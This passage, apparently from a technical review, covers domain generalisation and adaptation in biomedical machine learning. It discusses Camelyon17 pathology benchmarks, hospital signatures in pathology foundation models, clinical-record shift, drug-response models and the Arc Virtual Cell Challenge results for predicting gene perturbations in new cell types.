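Hospitals accumulate slides that nobody has annotated. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital to the training data, which turns the task from domain generalisation into domain adaptation. Every method in the table below except the first also used data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The alterations included changes of colour that imitate differences in staining.

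| Method | Uses unlabelled patches | Seen hospitals | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling without augmentation | No | 85.8 | 70.8 |
| Pooling | No | 90.6 | 82.0 |
| Pseudo-Label | Yes | 91.3 | 67.7 |
| DANN | Yes | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| FixMatch | Yes | 91.3 | 71.0 |
| CORAL | Yes | 90.4 | 77.9 |
| Noisy Student | Yes | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| SwAV | Yes | 92.3 | 91.4 |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy by 11 points without any data from the new hospital. It adds variation that is too weak in the training hospitals' data, so someone must know in advance that staining varies. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), a survey that tested many algorithms by holding out one domain at a time, also found that simple stain augmentation improved results considerably.

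Both alignment methods, CORAL and DANN, did worse than pooling with augmentation. Three other methods train on model predictions for the unlabelled patches. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update these predictions continually from the start of training, when many are wrong. Noisy Student was much more successful. It first trains a model fully on the labelled data, uses it to label the rest, and then trains a new model on everything.

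SwAV did best. It uses self-supervised pre-training to teach a model to put altered copies of the same image in the same cluster, then fine-tunes the model on the labelled hospitals. The pre-training uses no tumour labels, so it can't learn the shortcut that links stain to diagnosis.

The success did not carry over to other kinds of data. Across eight datasets, which also included text, satellite images and molecules, Sagawa and colleagues found clear gains from unlabelled data on only two, both image classification tasks. The methods that worked relied on augmentation, and nobody has an equally good way to alter a molecule or a gene expression profile without changing its label.

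### Pathology foundation models

Pathology foundation models use self-supervised pre-training on a much larger scale. Phikon, for example, learned from about 40 million tissue images. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) froze Phikon and trained only a Gaussian process classifier on its representations of the Camelyon17 patches. A Gaussian process predicts from how similar a patch is to the training patches and averages over many functions that fit them. They compared it with a faster approximation of the same method, a small neural network on the same representations, and two networks trained from scratch on raw images. All results are for the fifth hospital.

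| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Phikon | 97.3% | 0.992 | 3.1% |
| Gaussian process, faster approximation | Phikon | 84.8% | 0.994 | 30.4% |
| Small neural network | Phikon | 81.1% | 0.956 | 37.7% |
| U-Net | Raw images | 81.7% | 0.893 | 21.7% |
| Vision transformer | Raw images | 54.8% | 0.651 | 79.8% |

With accuracy at 97.3%, the unseen hospital is no longer a problem for this task, but a small network using the same representations reached only 81.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network couldn't make full use of the representations. The error rates suggest instead that its threshold for calling a patch tumour may have been too high. Half the test patches contain tumour, so the overall error rate is the average of the share of tumour patches missed and the share of normal patches flagged by mistake. The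 small network missed 37.7% of tumour patches, almost exactly twice its overall error rate of 18.9%, so nearly all its errors were missed tumours. The same is true of the faster Gaussian process, although its AUROC shows that it ranked the patches as well as the best model did.

At the new hospital, these two classifiers labelled too few patches as tumour, and a cutoff below 0.5 would have recovered much of the lost accuracy. A hospital could find that cutoff with a modest number of labelled patches. A poorly placed cutoff is a much milder problem than learning the wrong features, but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

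Zheng and colleagues ran the neural networks only once but averaged the Gaussian processes over five runs. They don't present the result as a WILDS leaderboard entry, because Phikon was trained on outside data. Detecting tumour in a small patch is also easier than diagnosing a patient.

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight foundation models on all 20 transfers from one of the five hospitals to another. For each transfer, Koyun trained a simple classifier on the first hospital's labels and tested it at the second. More labels from the first hospital made the predicted probabilities more accurate at the second. The opposite happened when Koyun moved classifiers between different diagnostic tasks, such as from lymph nodes to colon polyps. Extra source labels made the probabilities worse in 86–88% of cases where the AUROC on the target was below roughly 0.85, but in only 1–8% of cases where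 it was above. This is an association across combinations of models and datasets, but a plausible explanation is that extra source data makes a model more confident in a rule that doesn't hold elsewhere.

Foundation models have a smaller advantage in some other tasks. *Beyond Classification* (2026) tested the detection of dividing cells in images from a shifted domain. The best frozen foundation model had an F1 of 0.735, against 0.719 for ResNet-50, an older network fine-tuned on the source images. ResNet-50 scored higher on images from the source domain.

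### Does the model recognise the hospital?

A foundation model could learn to recognise each hospital's staining and scanner along with the biology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, training simple classifiers on the frozen representations to predict either the cancer type or the centre. For Phikon-v2, the classifiers identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

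They also defined a robustness index. For each patch, it looks at the 50 patches with the most similar representations:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, R is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, the original Phikon 0.84 and a model called UNI 0.88. Only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1.

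To see whether this harms predictions, de Jong and colleagues predicted each patch's cancer type from its nearest neighbours, then measured how often the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer came from the same centre as the patch. With five centres, chance would give 20%. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre over 95% of the time, so the model's mistakes came largely from matching patches by hospital rather than by cancer type.

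But this test used the same five centres for training and testing, so it doesn't measure accuracy at a new one. A classifier could also identify the centre from the original Phikon's representations 98.7% of the time, yet those representations supported 97.3% accuracy at an unseen Camelyon17 hospital. A likely reason is that Koh and colleagues built that dataset with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis. In the TCGA sample, by contrast, some centres supplied no cases of some cancers. Information about the hospital can reduce accuracy at a new hospital when the training data link hospital to outcome, because a classifier can then use it as a shortcut. That link is common, since specialist hospitals see sicker patients.

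Later tests cover more models and centres. In a study by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 foundation models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index where 1 means full robustness. Standardising the stain colours and then batch-correcting the representations did not remove the loss of accuracy between centres. The study's benchmark, PathoROB, includes 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), a new robustness measure ranked 20 models consistently across three benchmarks and correlated closely with how much classifiers built on the models relied on shortcuts. This correlation is the best evidence that hospital signatures in a representation affect the predictions made from it.

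Fine-tuning can weaken hospital signatures. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the PathoROB robustness index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 across all the models tested, to near 0.9 for most. The models' ability to separate biological classes changed little, so much of the hospital signature can be removed without greatly affecting how well a model recognises tissue.

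### Patient records

Coding habits, treatments and the mix of patients differ between hospitals and change over time, which is a problem for models that predict from patient records. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine*, studied intensive care patients at a single US hospital. They trained neural networks on data from 2008–2010 to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, and tested them on data from later years.

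The loss was largest for sepsis, where AUROC fell by up to 0.09. Among 100 admitted patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case in 2017–2019 than it had in its own period. A further experiment used all the data from 2008 to 2016 for training and treated groups of years as domains. Neither domain generalisation algorithms nor adaptation with unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 produced a more robust model than pooling the data. Because a hospital collects its own outcomes as time passes, the obvious alternative is to retrain with newer data.

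A new hospital with some outcome data of its own can start from a pre-trained model. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records*, took a model pre-trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and adapted it to a children's hospital in Toronto and to the intensive care data above. Over eight prediction tasks, it matched gradient boosting trained on all the local labels, and it was 13% better when only a few labels were available. After further pre-training on local records, it matched the fully trained local model with less than 1% of the labelled examples. The comparison with gradient boosting makes this a stronger result than most, which compare only against neural networks. Because the new hospital supplied both records and labels, the study is evidence for fine-tuning rather than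 for domain generalisation.

### More hospitals or a special algorithm

In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) compared the use of diverse data with special algorithms. They combined 334,812 intensive care stays from four public datasets in Europe and the United States to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. Moving a model to a dataset it was not trained on lowered AUROC by as much as 0.2.

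Training on several datasets reduced the loss in performance at new hospitals. The combined models did about as well as the best model trained on a single dataset, which is useful because a modeller can't know beforehand which single dataset will transfer best. Methods designed to improve generalisation gave no noticeable further benefit. Good results at a new hospital still depended on the training data including a similar hospital.

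This agrees with the DomainBed study of ordinary images, where carefully tuned pooling matched the specialised algorithms. Reported gains for such algorithms may be too high, because the usual way of testing them can leak information about the test domain (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*).

In pathology, Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a foundation model's robustness and the amount of data it was trained on. Larger collections usually come from more hospitals, so the correlation can't separate the effect of quantity from that of diversity. Making the network bigger helps less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with ordinary image networks. The foundation models were consistently more robust to changes in the images and generalised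 better, but medium-sized ones did as well as the largest. Yajnik and colleagues recommend improving the quality of the training data instead of adding parameters.

### Drug response without patient data

In *Out-of-distribution generalization from labelled and unlabelled gene expression data...*, Sharifi-Noghabi, Harjandi and colleagues (2021) introduced Velodrome, an early attempt to apply these ideas to drug response. Velodrome minimises the sum of three losses: the error on labelled cell lines, a term that aligns the representations of the different datasets, and a term that makes predictions for unlabelled samples consistent. It beat earlier methods on cell lines, xenografts and patients, including tissue types absent from the training data. The unlabelled samples include patients' expression profiles, so the method counts as domain generalisation only when it is applied to other groups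 of patients. As described earlier, it did no better than guessing when the DruID team ran it on mutations.

*FourierDrug* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to need no patient data. It treats each cancer type as a separate domain and trains one model per drug on GDSC cell lines.

1. A classifier learns to predict whether a cell line is sensitive or resistant.
2. A domain classifier tries to identify the cancer type from the representation, and adversarial training makes the encoder hide it.
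3. A further loss raises the cosine similarity between sensitive samples and lowers it between sensitive and resistant ones. It leaves the resistant samples free to spread out, on the reasoning that cells become resistant in many different ways.

The model computes the similarities after a Fourier transform, which rewrites the representation as a sum of waves. A transform that keeps every component preserves the angles between vectors, and therefore their cosine similarities. The loss would be the same without the transform, so any benefit probably comes from treating sensitive and resistant samples differently.

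Song and colleagues tested FourierDrug by holding out all the cell lines of one cancer type at a time, and its AUROC exceeded 0.9 for neuroblastoma, mesothelioma and acute myeloid leukaemia. In TCGA patients, it outperformed 12 earlier methods for fluorouracil, gemcitabine and temozolomide, but did slightly worse than two of them for cisplatin. Several of the earlier methods, including CODE-AE, had used patients' profiles in training.

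Song and colleagues chose FourierDrug's input genes using the test patients' expression profiles, but not their outcomes, and call this preprocessing at test time. A hospital that wanted to use the model on a new group of patients would have to choose the genes again and retrain the model, which domain generalisation is supposed to avoid.

Adding sources seems to help drug-response models a little. *Towards generalization of drug response prediction to single cells and patients* (Liu, Duan and Luo, 2024) tested scAdaDrug, an adaptation model, on predicting the response of single cells. Going from two source domains to three raised its average AUROC by about 0.01 in each of four settings, for example from 0.746 to 0.754. A much higher score of 0.859 on xenograft cells is unreliable, because Liu and colleagues picked the input genes by comparing the resistant and sensitive cells in the test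 data. The screen that transferred best between cell-line datasets, CTRPv2, was also the largest and covered the most drugs.

All of FourierDrug's labelled sources are cells grown in a dish, so adding more cancer types or screens would not capture the difference that matters most, between cultured cells and tumours in living bodies. A gene may predict drug sensitivity in every cancer type for a reason peculiar to cell culture, just as a stain may agree with the diagnosis equally often at every training hospital. Neither adversarial training nor IRM's penalty provides a basis for rejecting such a gene unless the training domains include labelled xenografts or patients.

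## Predicting gene and drug perturbations in new cell types

A drug-response model predicts one number for each pair of drug and cell line, while a perturbation model predicts how the activity of each of thousands of genes changes when an experimenter switches one gene off or adds a drug. Often, few or no perturbation experiments exist for the cell type of interest, so the model has to transfer what it learned in other cells.

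Most of the data come from Perturb-seq, in which researchers use CRISPR to alter one gene in each cell of a large pool, then sequence each cell's RNA separately. One version, CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), lowers a gene's activity, or knocks down the gene. Researchers average the RNA measurements of cells with the same knockdown and subtract the average for untreated control cells. This gives the change in expression of each of roughly 18,000 genes, usually on a log scale.

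Laboratories have perturbed thousands of genes in a few cell lines, such as the leukaemia line K562. Other cells are difficult or impossible to perturb, including rare cell types and cells that don't multiply outside the body (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Models meant to substitute for the missing experiments are called virtual cells.

### A new perturbation or a new cell type

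| What is new | What earlier experiments provide | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation | Effects of other perturbations in the same cell type | The average of those effects |
| The cell type | Effects of the same perturbation in other cell types | The average of those effects |
| Both | Effects of other perturbations in other cell types | No change |

A model's success on new perturbations is weak evidence that it will work in new cell types. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested a neural network, GEARS, on genes withheld from training, but trained and tested it within one cell line at a time. *VCBench* (2026) evaluates the two problems separately, withholding cell lines or donors in some tests and genes or compounds in others. It also notes that a withheld cell line may still resemble one in the training data.

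### Three ways to carry effects across

One approach is to pre-train on cell atlases, which are large collections of profiles from mostly unperturbed cells. scGPT and scFoundation learn from millions of these profiles which genes tend to be active together. But correlation doesn't determine what a knockdown will do. If a third gene controls both genes A and B, their activity rises and falls together, yet knocking down A may leave B unchanged.

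The second is pre-training on perturbation data from other cell types, which record what happens after a knockdown. State, a model from Arc Institute, uses both kinds of data. According to Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, one part of State learned to represent cells from 167 million profiles of unperturbed cells. The other part learned how those representations change from over 100 million perturbed cells in 70 human cell contexts. Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. State therefore predicts changes for sets of cells. *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (Adduri, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on large datasets, State was over 30% better than earlier models at telling the effects of different perturbations apart.

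The third approach is to fine-tune on some perturbations measured in the new cell type. This can correct for responses specific to that cell type, but it requires running those experiments first.

### Simple baselines against deep models

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven models: GEARS and CPA, which are neural networks for predicting perturbation effects, and five foundation models, including scGPT and scFoundation. They asked the models' developers to review the benchmark code so that mistakes in running the models would not understate their performance.

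The first test used K562 cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline just sums the two separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_control

If perturbation A raises a gene's expression by 1.0 on the log scale relative to the control and perturbation B raises it by 0.5, the pair is predicted to raise it by 1.5. All seven models had substantially higher errors than this sum, partly because only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene (4%) differed detectably from it. None of the models found these exceptions better than a baseline that predicts no change from the control.

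The second test was on single genes absent from training, in K562 and in RPE1, a line from the retina. Here the baselines were the average effect of the training perturbations and a small linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the expression of each measured gene after each perturbation, and b is each gene's average across perturbations. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for a perturbation, so the model learns only the 100 weights in W. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

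With this linear model, the modeller can also compare pre-training data by changing only the gene descriptions.

| Source of the descriptions | Result |
|---|---|
| scGPT or scFoundation, pre-trained on cell atlases | Better than the average, but not consistently better than descriptions from the training data |
| Perturbation effects measured in another screen | Consistently better than every other model |

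The perturbation descriptions in the second row came from K562 when predicting RPE1, and from RPE1 when predicting K562. They worked better for genes that behaved more similarly in the two lines. Because only the descriptions differ, the result is strong evidence that perturbation data is more useful than atlas data. However, the winning model for RPE1 already had K562 data on knockdowns of genes that were new to the RPE1 training data. It also learned W from other RPE1 knockdowns.

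Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues list their use of only four datasets as a limitation, but other groups have found similar results. *Systema* reports that the average effect of the training perturbations performs about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on some measures in some newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open.

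### The 2025 challenge and its scoring

Arc Institute runs an annual competition called the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the first one, in 2025, it knocked down 300 genes in H1, a human embryonic stem cell line. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) reports that 150 of these genes were used for training, 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test. Teams could also use any outside data. The task was to predict the effects of new perturbations in a cell type for which teams already had some perturbation data.

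Three metrics decided the ranking:

- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) checks whether a predicted effect is closer to the true effect of its own gene than to those of other genes.
- The differential expression score checks whether the model finds the genes that change significantly.
- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average error over all genes.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on MAE. Because the rules didn't penalise scores below the baseline, the leading teams could ignore MAE and optimise the other two metrics.

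This rewarded exaggerated predictions. PDS summed the absolute differences over all genes, so it depended on the size of a prediction. Suppose knocking down gene A changes two measured genes by (2, 2), and knocking down gene B changes them by (0.5, 0). A model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for A. This is 3 away from A's true effect but only 0.5 from B's, so the model gets no credit for A. If the modeller multiplies the prediction by ten, to (5, 5), the distances become 6 and 9.5, and the prediction is correctly matched to A. But the average error per gene doubles from 1.5 to 3, which is worse than the error of 2 from predicting no change.

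One participating team, gmdbioinformatics, analyzed this effect during the competition in a blog post, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, and reported that some transformations applied to random data scored higher than the top models. Arc Institute argues that the scaling alone was not enough to win, since teams still needed real biological signal for the differential expression score.

The winning entry, from BioMap Research, combined a foundation model based on scFoundation with protein descriptions and simple statistics on each gene's average expression and how often it changes in the training data. The team said that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines. TransPert, which placed third, is a statistical method that averages a perturbation's effects over other cell lines, giving more weight to similar ones. Altos Labs won a separate prize for the best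 average rank on seven metrics with a generative model pre-trained on about 7 million cells and fine-tuned on stem-cell data. All these approaches used perturbation data from outside H1.

### The average over other cell types

In the 2026 challenge, teams received no training set, only control cells from six cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. They had to predict the effects of 300 gene knockdowns in each line. Public screens already covered 277 of the 300 genes in K562 and 298 in two other lines, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Since mainly the cell types were new, the natural baseline was to average each knockdown's measured effects across other cell lines.

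Here is an invented example, with changes in four measured genes after the same knockdown.

| Measured gene | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Average | New line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Predicting no change in the new line gives a total squared error of 6.93. Predicting the average of the three other lines gives 2.28, which is two-thirds lower, without any model. The average also has a lower error than copying any single line (3.26, 2.77 and 2.87), because the differences specific to each line partly cancel.

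Nearly all the remaining error comes from gene D, which responds only in the new line. To remove this error, a model would have to predict from the control cells that D will respond. Predicting a change of 1.5 reduces the error by 2.25 if the gene responds and increases it by the same amount if it doesn't, so the model must be right more than half the time to reduce the error on average.

Arc Institute's analysis of the 2026 results gives an idea of how much there is to gain. The measured effects of the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55. Suppose this is a correlation, and that each effect is the sum of a part shared by all lines and an independent part peculiar to one line. The average over m lines then correlates with a new line at

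0.55 / √(0.55 + 0.45/m)

This is 0.55 for one line, 0.66 for three and 0.71 for ten, and it cannot exceed 0.74, the limit for any model that knows only the shared part. Some of the rest is probably measurement noise.

### The 2026 results

Of the six metrics in the 2026 scoring, one measures whether each prediction matches its own gene, two measure the size of the errors, and three compare the genes predicted to change with those that did. On each metric, predicting the panel's average response for every knockdown scores 0, and the agreement between two halves of the real cells scores 1. The matching metric now compares only the direction of the change, so exaggerating the change no longer raises the score.

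Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, describe VenusCell, an entry that AI agents built under a researcher's direction. Its first useful version averaged the responses in related public cell lines. It scored 0.108, which would have ranked 596th of 1,458 teams on the public leaderboard. The median score was 0.071, and 37% of teams scored below zero.

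The largest single improvement came from predicting the size of each response separately from its direction, which raised the score from 0.134 or so to 0.179. The grader's squared error is approximately

1 − 2ρc + ρ²

where c is the cosine between the predicted and true changes, and ρ is the ratio of their sizes. The error is lowest when ρ = c. With c = 0.5, a prediction of the full size has an error of 1, no better than predicting no change, while one of half the size has an error of 0.75. As in 2025, the metric had a floor at zero, so early versions of VenusCell all got 0 on it and the agents could not see whether a change had helped. The final version scored 0.220 on the test lines, 102nd of 807 teams.

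The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.335, and X-team, from the drug company Xaira, came third with 0.326. Only 0.02 separated second place from seventh. The leading teams whose methods are known started from measured effects in other cell lines and adjusted them for the new one.

| Team | Perturbation data | Method |
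|---|---|---|
| Illumina | Its own atlas, covering over 200 disease-related cell lines | Statistical meta-analysis that gives more weight to the more relevant experiments |
| FlowState | 222 public datasets from 128 studies and 86 cell contexts | Separate modules for the direction, size and cell-to-cell spread of each effect, without a pre-trained foundation model |
| X-team | Over 37 million cells, partly from its own screens | A foundation model's predictions, combined with measured effects and corrected statistically |

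Illumina (2026) attributes its win to its atlas. The size of its lead makes that plausible, but the teams used different methods as well as different data, so the ranking can't separate the effects of the two. FlowState's result shows that careful work on public data can beat a foundation model with private data.

Even the best entries predicted little that was specific to a cell type. Among the top ten on the public leaderboard, the predicted effects of a knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, far above the measured 0.55. The entries also predicted too many changes. A real knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Scores were lower on U-87MG, a brain-tumour line in which a typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines. David Burke, an adviser to Arc Institute,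 said the models do not yet add much to a measurement from another cell line.

### Choosing a model without measurements in the new cells

Teams could submit only two predictions a day to the public leaderboard, so VenusCell's agents needed their own way to test the thousands of versions they tried. They held out public cell lines and treated them as new, and the choice of line made a very large difference.

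| Held-out cells | Correlation with the official score |
|---|---|
| Two lines similar to the training lines | 0.24 |
| A stem-cell line unlike any training line | 0.79 |
| The same stem cells, with RNA counts reduced to the challenge's level | 0.88 |

The first test overstated the official score threefold. The last adjustment mattered because the stem cells had about 54,000 RNA counts each, against a median of 20,000 in the challenge lines, which made them less noisy. Before the adjustment, one change that raised the official score by 0.0115 looked like a loss of 0.010. These correlations rest on at most 47 submissions, but they agree with the earlier results on source validation data. A validation set is useful only if it differs from the training data in roughly the way the target does.

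### A model that beats the average

In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (1 December 2026), Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues reported a foundation model that clearly outperforms the average. CellGemma is a language model trained on 564 million single-cell profiles. Its developers, mainly at Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs and gene knockdowns, across 235 cell lines.

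They trained the model to predict how far each response departs from the population average, instead of the whole response. The idea is the same as subtracting drug averages before scoring drug-response models, but applied to training. A model that predicts the whole response can greatly lower its loss by learning the shared part, which the baseline already supplies.

Across 32 held-out settings, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal in the correlation of expression changes, compared with 33% for the population average and 31% for the best published model of similarly broad coverage. At least on this measure, the result overturns the earlier finding that foundation models can't beat an average, but not the finding about linear models that use perturbation data, which are a stronger baseline.

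The team also used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. In laboratory tests, some compounds absent from the training data did so and made the immune cells kill more cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. This kind of test is closer to practical use than any expression score. Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 challenge, argues in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that developers should evaluate virtual cells on the final task because RNA is only an indirect record of a cell's state.

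### Matching pre-training data to the task

Pre-training helps most when the data record the kind of change the model has to predict. An atlas shows which cell states exist, which describes the input distribution, P(X), but only a perturbation experiment shows how a cell responds, P(Y | X). The comparison of descriptions in the linear model is the clearest evidence for this. The leading 2026 entries are consistent with it, as is the drug-response result, where scFoundation's representation barely improved the ranking of cell lines within a drug.

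The number of cells in a perturbation dataset is a poor guide to its value for predicting responses in a new cell type. For example, a screen of 100 million cells from 70 cell contexts gives a model only 70 examples of how a cell type's control state affects its response, the same pseudoreplication problem as in drug screens. Screening more knockdowns in K562 helps a model predict the effects of knocking down new genes, but predicting responses in a new cell type requires screens in more cell types, preferably similar ones.

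CellGemma combines broad pre-training, perturbation data from 235 cell lines and a training target that excludes the average, so its lead can't be credited to the size of the pre-training set alone. A modeller who can run a small screen in the new cell type can first try a less demanding method, which describes each knockdown by its effects in a well-studied line and uses the new measurements to fit the 100 weights that translate between that line and the new cell type.
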